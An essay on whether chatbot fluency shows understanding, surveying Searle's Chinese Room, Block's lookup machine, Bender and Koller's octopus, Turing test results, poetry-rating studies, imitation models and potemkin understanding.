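Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to work by Roger Schank at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and receives batches of Chinese characters, which he can't read. He follows an English rule book to choose which characters to pass out in response, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they can't tell his replies from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. In Chinese he runs the entire program and understands nothing, so Searle concludes that running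 a program is never sufficient for understanding.

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This answer assumes that no part of a person can understand something the person doesn't, which is very close to the point in dispute. But Searle can fairly complain that his critics' main reason for saying the system understands is that it gives the right answers.

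The Chinese Room shows less about evidence than people often suppose. Searle concludes that two systems could give the same answers although only one understands. In 1980, a passer-by who pushed a question in Chinese under a door and got a good reply would still have been right to bet that a Chinese speaker had written it, because nobody had the kind of rule book Searle imagined.

Searle also makes a stronger claim, that a computer has zero understanding, whatever program it runs. If that is true, the prior odds for any chatbot are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. However, Searle is talking about intentionality, the property of being about something in the world, which he doesn't think symbols get from rules for manipulating them. A room that answered reliably would be hard to fault by the weaker standard of choosing content to suit the asker, even if the characters meant nothing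 to the man inside.

Nonzero also disputes the stronger claim. Searle wrote that programs have syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (a connection to what the symbols stand for). A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers that work like coordinates on a map, where words of similar meaning lie close together. On a toy map with axes for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Searle's rule book has no such map. He could reply that coordinates are just more symbols, with nothing connecting them to actual snakes. Nonzero answers that models with cameras do connect words to things. This seems to me the better argument as far as it goes, but it depends on how models use their maps, which only research on their internals can establish.

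### Brooks's two positions

Brooks has been on both sides of this dispute. In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* he gave the systems reply, and added that no individual neuron in a person's brain understands Chinese either. He also argued that we are misled by how slow the room is. Searle would need decades to follow the rules, and it is hard to believe that anything so slow understands a language. But this is no reason to doubt that a computer running the same program billions of times faster understands it.

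In 2023 Brooks asked ChatGPT 3.5 in Chinese who the artist Ai Weiwei is, and people told him the answer was in perfectly good Chinese. He concluded that Searle's Chinese room now exists. Its rule book is the model's parameters, which fit on a laptop, and it replies at conversational speed. He wrote that if he kept to his 2002 argument, he would have to say that ChatGPT understands Chinese. He still denied that it does, because it lacks grounding, and admitted that his old and present selves "are not being intellectually coherent".

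Brooks could keep his argument about speed and still deny on other grounds that ChatGPT understands, because the argument removes only one reason for denying that the room does. The systems reply is harder to reconcile with that denial. In 2002 he held that the whole system does understand Chinese, and that imaginary system had no more contact with the physical world than ChatGPT 3.5 has. A lack of grounding therefore rules out understanding in both or in neither. He could point out that the room converses perfectly, while ChatGPT 3.5 seemed human only "as long as you don't poke it too deep". But that is an objection to ChatGPT's behaviour, and a better model could overcome it.

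### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine for which the systems reply has little appeal, because the system as a whole is obviously stupid. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

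Nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate, which he calls arbitrary, of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. A conversation of 100 of them would then require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a list with one entry per atom could cover conversations of only five sentences. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute it.

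That reply also shows how limited his conclusion is. Shieber (2006) proposes that we expect statistical rather than logical proof from the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to distinguish a machine from a person. He considers this weakening too slight to matter in practice. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) relates the longest test that a memorising machine could pass to the size of its storage and the density of the information in it. *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) describes how philosophers came to hold both that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence and that only "orneriness" would make us deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. These views are compatible if passing is very strong evidence but not proof.

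Block has another example that needs no impossible machine. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. He looks like a genius until we learn his method. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence. Jones's brilliant moves do stop being evidence of his intelligence, but only because we have found out how he chose them.

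We would need similar facts about a chatbot. ChatGPT 3.5 is not Block's machine, as its parameters occupy about 700 gigabytes, which is far too little to store every conversation. It could still echo its training text in places, and a sonnet about a robot that longs to feel is a likely place. Block also suggested a more practical hybrid that would combine a small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone told ELIZA "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" because it reacted to the word "father". In an online Turing Test from October 2023 that Brooks cites, ELIZA passed as human in 27% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 14%, and real people in 63%. A few minutes of passable conversation are therefore not strong evidence that a program is doing more than using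 such tricks.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages the small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus can't give any, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

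Unlike the man in the room and the lookup machine, the octopus fails. One bad reply about a bear shows the islander that it doesn't understand, which months of small talk had not revealed. So the story supports judging understanding by behaviour, provided someone asks a question that a respondent who understands would answer differently from one who doesn't.

The general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* is separate from the story and depends on defining meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Bender and Koller argue that a system that receives only forms can't learn from them what speakers intend to communicate.

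Van Duijn and colleagues report several replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a prime number. People learn what one is through its connections to division and counting, and a model could learn those connections from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and that a model trained on the community's writing may be able to refer to it too. Piantadosi and Hill's reply suits "What is a robot?" particularly well because a definition of a robot consists of its relations to other concepts, such as machines, sensing and autonomy.

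Some experimental evidence supports this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described a small grid world to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of direction words. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned how the directions relate to each other. Researchers disagree about how much such results prove. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

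Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't apply directly to today's chatbots. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, whereas developers now also train chatbots on people's preferences and often on images. Some models also write code, run it and check whether it fails, though van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback reaches them mostly as more text. Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about the bear. Either models can learn more about the world from text than Bender and Koller allow, or the training text already contains so much advice about bears that the question is no longer a good test.

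### The case for machine understanding

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make a strong case for treating fluent language as evidence of understanding in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (BBS) to 25 commentaries on their earlier article. They observe that people can now have long, coherent conversations with the leading models, and they find it hard to maintain that these models "do not understand language at all", even if the models understand it differently from people.

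Futrell and Mahowald's main target is an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman. It holds that language models can't have learned grammar, because grammar depends on sentence structure and the models learn statistics about strings of words. The argument cites Noam Chomsky, who used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957 to show that such statistics are not enough, since it is grammatical even though its words hardly ever occur together. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings may represent much more than strings, just as children learn language from sounds and end up knowing more than sound patterns. They also cite studies in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. An earlier network relied on word order, but models trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned to use sentence structure.

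Futrell and Mahowald object to some of the tests that critics set. One asked models to pretend that "glart" is both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure of the answer themselves. They tried the test on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the answer the critics had in mind and added that the answer might change if the verb "glart" took its subject and object in a different order from the English "please". They admit that a single prompt is a poor way to evaluate a model, whether the result is an impressive success or a failure.

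Long conversations are much better evidence of understanding than one fluent sonnet. A program with no command of language might produce a good reply by luck or by a trick, but it would be very unlikely to stay coherent for hours. The strength of the evidence also depends a lot on the human partner. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Friendly users seldom ask anything that would expose a misunderstanding, while an expert looking for weaknesses does. Turing compared his test to an oral examination.

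The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Futrell and Mahowald. Rapaport counts them among those who infer from chatbots' success in conversation that chatbots show signs of intelligence or thinking. Their 2025 defence of AI cognition starts from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, which they take to be literally true. They argue that if it answers questions, it must know things, and if it knows things, it must have beliefs. This approach is attractive because it stops a critic from dismissing a chatbot's mind merely by describing the machinery, since one could dismiss a person's mind the same way by describing neurons. But with the robot sonnet, we don't yet know whether the chatbot answered the question, as the argument assumes, or only produced something that looks like an answer.

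*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, by a robotics group at Brown University, takes the opposite view. The paper notes that ChatGPT can now effortlessly write a sonnet on demand, one of the tasks in Turing's original paper. But the researchers regard language models as very sophisticated "calculators" for words, and they say that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence. They may well be right, but most good evidence isn't sufficient, so this is no reason to disregard what a chatbot says.

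### Understanding English and understanding the question

I think Futrell and Mahowald are right about language in general, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot understood the question "What is a robot?" Meno's list of virtues was in fluent Greek, and it still missed Socrates's question.

Brooks had a comparable experience with ChatGPT in early 2023. He was moving a program he had worked on for more than 30 years from a Mac with an Intel-type processor to one with Apple's M1 chip, and his old method of running instructions that his compiler had just written into memory had stopped working. When he asked ChatGPT for help, he says, it gave a perfect explanation in several paragraphs, starting with "on an M1 Macintosh", but every word was right for the old machine and wrong for the new one. It described the method he had already been using for over ten years. Perhaps ChatGPT had missed the point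 of his question, or perhaps it understood him but lacked the facts about the M1. Both explanations are consistent with fluent English, so he couldn't have told which was true from the quality of the prose.

If a chatbot has mastered the language, its fluency becomes weaker evidence that it understood any particular question. It will probably write fluently whether or not it understood, so the probability of a fluent answer is close to 1 in both cases, and so is the likelihood ratio. We therefore have to judge the content. For the robot question, this means checking for exclusion, reason and substitution, which a chatbot that understood the editors is more likely to achieve than one that merely writes well.

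## How readers judge fluent text

Researchers have run many experiments on how people judge machine-written text, but they have mostly asked people whether they liked the text or thought a person wrote it. Readers can like a text and think a person wrote it even when it doesn't answer the question.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments on poetry in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They chose five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five imitations of each poet. Davis (2024) reports in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that the prompt asked only for a short poem in the poet's style. Porter and Machery used the first five results, regardless of quality.

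In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each saw ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations, and decided whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Hedrih (2025), in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, adds that the five poems participants least often judged to be human-written were all by human poets.

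In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and wit. According to Nature Asia's press release *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing. The group told that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings for 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had really written them. The group told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the human ones.

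Porter and Machery think the imitations did well because they were easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and two thirds knew nothing about the poet they were assigned. When they explained their guesses, they complained more often about human poems than about imitations that the poem "doesn't make sense". They also expected to like human poetry better, so they took enjoying a poem as a sign that a person had written it. Participants with more experience of poetry guessed no more accurately.

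Neither experiment tested whether a poem answered a question, and ChatGPT hadn't been asked one. The closest of the 14 ratings measured how meaningful a poem was and how well it conveyed a theme. The *Snakeskin* sonnet about the robot that longs to feel would probably score well on both, since its theme is obvious.

### Davis's critique

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and was appalled by the "staggering banality" of ChatGPT's half. He found almost no original thoughts or phrases in it, except possibly a tale about a greedy merchant who repents. Nearly all the imitations have a regular alternating beat, and most consist of four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Apart from the Shakespeare imitations, which are at least sonnets, they don't resemble the poets' styles. The Whitman poems are expansive in mood and the Plath poems angry, as if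 an untalented poet had read a one-sentence summary of each author. If Davis is right, ChatGPT often failed to do even what the prompt literally asked, which was to write in the poet's style. Nobody asked the participants about this, so they had no reason to penalise it.

Davis also argues that the poems are easy to tell apart. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of each half of the collection, but he devised it after reading the poems, so that figure is probably too high. He then tried the rule on an anthology of 702 poems and got 85% right. The anthology dates from 1987, so this tests only how often the rule mistakes a human poet for ChatGPT. He expects that readers would also score very high if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind, though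 he hasn't tested this. His rule doesn't help with two robot sonnets, because it attributes every Shakespearean sonnet to ChatGPT.

Some of the imitations were partly copied. One of the "Chaucer" poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of the "Dickinson" poems begins with a complete stanza by Emily Dickinson. The scoring counted participants as wrong if they thought a human had written the Chaucer poem, although Chaucer wrote every word of it. Two or three such poems can't account for the overall result, but they show that chatbots sometimes act like Block's chess player, who looks brilliant because he is passing on a grandmaster's moves.

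Davis agrees with Porter and Machery's explanation of the ratings. He allows that somebody might reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one, and he suspects that poets with more popular appeal, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT. But he denies that the preference is strong evidence of the poems' quality. In 1929 the critic I. A. Richards described giving his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. They praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne. This makes ChatGPT's success less impressive, since mediocre human poets had also won readers' praise, but it is also a reason to distrust readers' ratings in general.

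Judges' confidence isn't a reliable guide either. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews studies in which people felt very sure who or what had made poems, other texts, faces and videos, but were right only about as often as if they had guessed.

### Conversations with a hidden partner

Unlike the reader of a poem, the judge in a Turing Test can ask questions. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing Test event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

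Language models have done much better, though their results again depend heavily on the character they play. Brooks's figures from October 2023 come from the first version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). In each game, an interrogator chatted online with one partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether it was human. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 41% of games in the first version and 49.7% in the revised version. That prompt told it to be young and sassy, type mostly in lower case, misspell words and be bad at maths. With its worst prompt, it passed in only 6% of games. Telling a model to make more mistakes generally helped. Typing errors may count as fluency in a casual chat, but they have nothing to do with understanding a question.

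In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled version with 500 paid participants and a similar prompt. Of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, 43% were about style, such as spelling and tone, and 10% were about knowledge and reasoning. Interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right in 78% of their games. This is only a correlation, and those participants may have been better interrogators anyway.

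Turing's own version of the test is harder for the machine, because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must choose between them. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), students and paid participants played 1,023 such games of up to five minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose it 36% of the time when its prompt contained only some background information and the instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing Test that it was human. In a replication with 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time.

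In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. With no time limit, 36 of their 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. Only 16 of 37 were right in the game Turing had used as a comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain why other researchers' models passed. This is possible, as their median game against the computer took about 12 minutes, but the length of a game didn't predict whether their interrogators were right, and GPT-5 passed with 15 minutes. Their prompt seems at least as likely an explanation, because it asked GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, and Jones and Bergen's results suggest that a chatbot without a casual persona is much easier to spot.

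The most recent of these tests took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because the language has far less training text than English and its written and spoken forms differ widely. They had ChatGPT write its own role instructions and told it roughly how long the human's answer was so that length wouldn't give it away. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count a result as a pass if it doesn't differ significantly from chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

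Segersven and Henttonen's analysis of the judges' reasons is more informative than the pass itself. In 23 rounds, a judge explicitly cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Those judges were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one round, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended exercising, and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first as human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. They give this as an example of how the cue misled people. The advice about Bitcoin was more specific, but the judge cited only style.

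The table shows how often interrogators took each kind of partner for human. In the games with two partners, they had to choose one as the human, so 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

| Test | Partners and time limit | ELIZA | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2023, revised | One, 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-3.5 20%, GPT-4 49.7% (best prompts) | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | One, 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
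| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | Two, 5 minutes | 23% | Meta's LLaMA 3.1 56%, GPT-4.5 73% (with persona) | The remainder in each pairing |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026, replication | Two, 15 minutes | 17% | LLaMA 3.1 56%, GPT-5 59% (with persona) | The remainder in each pairing |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Two, no limit | Not tested | GPT-4-Turbo 3% | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Two, no limit | Not tested | ChatGPT 5.2 44% | 47%, with 8% undecided |

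### What passing measures

Interrogators compare their partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, so GPT-4.5 could seem human more often than real people did. This comparison also explains some of ELIZA's successes, since a few interrogators chose the 1960s program because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and that models no longer stand out for lacking knowledge. In the 2026 games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, and one of their more accurate reasons for calling a partner human was that the partner didn't know something.

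A chatbot can fail the Turing test by answering well, so failing doesn't show that it misunderstood the questions. Suppose an interrogator asks "What is a robot?" and one partner gives ISO's definition, which describes an actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy. The other types "idk, like a metal guy that does stuff". Most interrogators would probably pick the second as human, and they would usually be right, even though the first gave a much better answer.

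The passes support the view that the leading models can handle ordinary conversation, but they are weak evidence that a model understood any one question. In the 15-minute games each conversation had a median of 22 messages, and GPT-5 had to respond acceptably to whatever a stranger typed. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. That is a fair point, though they also wonder whether those people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same acting instructions. Brooks wrote in 2023 that the Turing Test had "evaporated" as a clear indication of intelligence, and the later passes have given him no reason to change his mind.

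### Style mistaken for ability

Style can mislead judges even when they know a machine wrote the text. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller, publicly available language models on people's conversations with ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether a cheap model could acquire ChatGPT's abilities by copying its answers.

Gudibande and colleagues asked about 70 paid raters to compare the copies' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without telling them which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the best copy's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters had missed the errors.

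One of the prompts asked how a machine-learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong. A rater would have had to know the two methods or take the time to look them up to notice this.

The experiment is often a better parallel to the robot question than the poetry studies are, because many of the prompts were real questions. But Gudibande and colleagues asked the raters which response they preferred, not whether it answered the question. The copy explained actor-critic incorrectly, but it compared the two methods, as the prompt required. The untrained models often strayed from the task while the copies stayed on it, so the training had improved literal compliance and perhaps some of the understanding behind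 it. The experiment shows only that the raters failed to notice a lack of knowledge.

The ratings partly reflected the models' ability, though style also raised them a lot. They rose when Gudibande and colleagues started from a larger and more capable model, but soon levelled off when the researchers only added more of ChatGPT's conversations to the training data.

Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones. Grading with a language model is cheap and avoids the boredom that human raters can feel after many answers. However, agreement between GPT-4 and the raters doesn't show that either was right, since both could be favouring the same confident manner. A leading model of 2026 would probably spot the errors about actor-critic. But if an evaluator asks it only which response is better, it may still rate a response higher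 for being well organised, and the evaluator may take that rating as evidence of a good answer.

### From one good answer to the next

In a narrower, more successful experiment, Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia. Its accuracy on similar questions came close to ChatGPT's. Someone who tried only such questions might conclude that the model was nearly as good as ChatGPT at everything.

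For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, covering 79 tasks, of how people revise their expectations about one question after learning whether a respondent got another one right. People did this consistently enough that a program could learn to predict their expectations, but language models' real strengths often didn't match those expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people trusted it with questions it got wrong.

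This study gives Brooks's argument about performance and competence some experimental support. Participants predicted whether answers would be correct, which is closer to what an evaluator needs than whether they liked a text. But they hadn't seen the answers, and the tasks were standard test questions. The study doesn't show how much a good sonnet about robots raises people's expectations of a chatbot's other answers about robots.

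### Comparing two robot sonnets by eye

In *Sonnets by ChatGPT*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins shows how an expert reads a chatbot's poem. He asked ChatGPT three times, in the same words, for a sonnet extolling biological evolution, and got three different ones. He corrected the metre of the first and objected to its final word, "love". In the second, he criticised some of the rhymes and pointed out that songs don't carve. He thought the third was the best, although "tapestry" was a bit of a cliché.

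The third sonnet also contains the lines "Mutation's brush on DNA's design, / Selects the strong". This is a mistake, because mutation supplies the variation and natural selection does the selecting. Dawkins has spent much of his career explaining that distinction to the public, but he didn't mention the mistake. Perhaps he was making allowances for poetry, and he did leave those lines out of the combined version he made afterwards. But he had set out to look at ChatGPT's "poetic creativity", and nearly all his comments are about the verse.

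Dawkins combined eight lines from the third sonnet, four from the first and a couplet from the second, then improved the couplet. The resulting poem reads well. Sections of a poem are easy to exchange when none of them depends on what came before. Brooks's lines would be harder to rearrange, because his robot makes a map, uses it to plan a path and then sets off.

Several of these biases are likely to affect a comparison of Brooks's sonnet with ChatGPT's. The audience at MIT presumably knew who wrote which poem, which may have counted against ChatGPT, since Porter and Machery's participants rated a poem lower when they thought an AI had written it. Hiding the names would remove that bias, but the remaining bias would probably favour ChatGPT. Brooks's poem has object libraries, laser maps and a clumsy rhyme, and a reader who knows nothing about warehouse robots could easily decide that it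 doesn't make sense. Some readers might even think a machine wrote it, though others might take the bad rhyme as a sign of a human author.

Asking readers whether each poem tells them what a robot is would be better than asking which they prefer. But they would still need to know something about robots, and most would discover the technical point of Brooks's fourth line only by asking him what he meant by "see".

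## Follow-up questions about the same concept

An examiner who suspects that a student has memorised an answer asks another question. Turing (1950) recommended doing the same with machines. He was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a British neurologist, who had said the year before that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings either. Universities already use oral examinations, or *viva voce*, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he suggested giving one to a machine that wrote a sonnet.

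### Turing's examination of a sonnet-writer

In Turing's imaginary oral exam, a machine is questioned about a sonnet it wrote, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the words "or better" make it tempting to agree. The machine correctly replies that it wouldn't scan, since "a summer's day" fills the last four syllables of a ten-syllable line and "a spring day" has only three. To see this, the machine has to apply the rules of metre to a line that isn't in the poem.

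The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which has the right rhythm. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A witness that had learned only that other phrases don't scan could not give this answer, because it requires knowing what the comparison is for.

Next the interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick, the hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. "In a way," says the witness. The interrogator then offers a counterexample to what the witness said about winter, pointing out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness keeps its earlier reason and explains that the counterexample fails because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. It also notices the joke, saying that it doesn't think the interrogator is serious.

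Most of the questions depend on the answers before them, so a candidate can't easily prepare for them. Turing thought that if a machine's answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, even Jefferson would not call it "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to mean something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on.

### ChatGPT in the witness's place

In *A Dialogue, Second*, a 2023 post on his blog, Grimmelmann put Turing's questions to ChatGPT. Asked about "a spring day", ChatGPT correctly attributed the line to Shakespeare and said that the phrase could certainly be used, although summer better suggests the peak of beauty and warmth. It didn't mention the metre until the interrogator told it that "a winter's day" would scan. It then agreed, but objected, much as Turing's witness did, that winter suggests cold and death. It wrongly denied that *The Pickwick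 Papers* explicitly associates Mr Pickwick with Christmas, which he spends at Dingley Dell in one of the book's best-known chapters. When the interrogator brought up Christmas as a winter's day, ChatGPT agreed that the comparison "could be a fitting one".

Another writer tried the same questions in April 2023, with similar results. ChatGPT again discussed what spring suggests and overlooked the metre. The writer left out the remark that "a winter's day" would scan, and ChatGPT never mentioned scansion. At the end it granted that some people might connect Mr Pickwick with Christmas.

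ChatGPT answered the winter question well, giving a reason that a teacher would have accepted. Its failure on the Christmas remark seems to me the most revealing. Turing's interrogator mentions Mr Pickwick to attack the claim about winter, but in both conversations ChatGPT treated the remark as a new topic and politely agreed with it, without defending or withdrawing its earlier reason.

Turing's dialogue is so widely reprinted that it was almost certainly in ChatGPT's training data. If ChatGPT had answered "It wouldn't scan", that would have been weak evidence of understanding, since it could have copied the line. ChatGPT's failures are harder to dismiss, because the right answers were available to copy. Its answer to another of Turing's questions suggests that it wasn't copying. Turing's witness gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, but ChatGPT gave the correct total, 105721, both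 times.

Still, these were two conversations with an early chatbot. A current model's answer would probably mention the metre, and we couldn't easily tell whether the model had worked that out or repeated it from its training data.

The replays also differed from a real viva because both interrogators asked ChatGPT about Shakespeare's poem, whereas Turing's witness defends its own. ChatGPT had just written each of them a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. Grimmelmann's describes the bridge as "red and silver" and rhymes "symmetry" with "sturdy". An examiner could have asked where the silver was, since the real bridge is red, and whether "sturdy" was there only for the rhyme. Nobody had published model answers to such questions, because the poem was new.

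Asked to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, Turing's imaginary machine replied, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." According to the blog post *ChatGPT and the Defecating Duck* (2023), the historian Jessica Riskin found this refusal a far more persuasive sign of intelligence than ChatGPT's attempt. But the same reply would suit a request for a sonnet about anything, so it fails the substitution test.

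### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment based on follow-up questions. They asked models to define a concept and then to use it.

Their theory starts from the way exams work for people. Somebody who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and also write wrong haikus. Because human misunderstandings are few and systematic, an examiner can detect them with a handful of questions. Formally, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to the pieces it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions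 S that only a correct human interpretation can get entirely right:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if it gets everything in the keystone right but its interpretation still differs from f\*. Each piece of text on which the two differ is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, an exam that tests people's understanding may not work for models.

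Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate this with rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then asked it to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize that those words don't rhyme would be unlikely to choose "soft". "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, would attribute such inconsistencies to separate mechanisms working in parallel inside the model.

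For the main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, including the Shakespearean sonnet, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone, and seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then set three kinds of task:

- In classification, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, game-theory problems by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.
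- In generation, the model produced an instance under extra constraints. For a literary technique, it might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to complete a haiku with a missing section.

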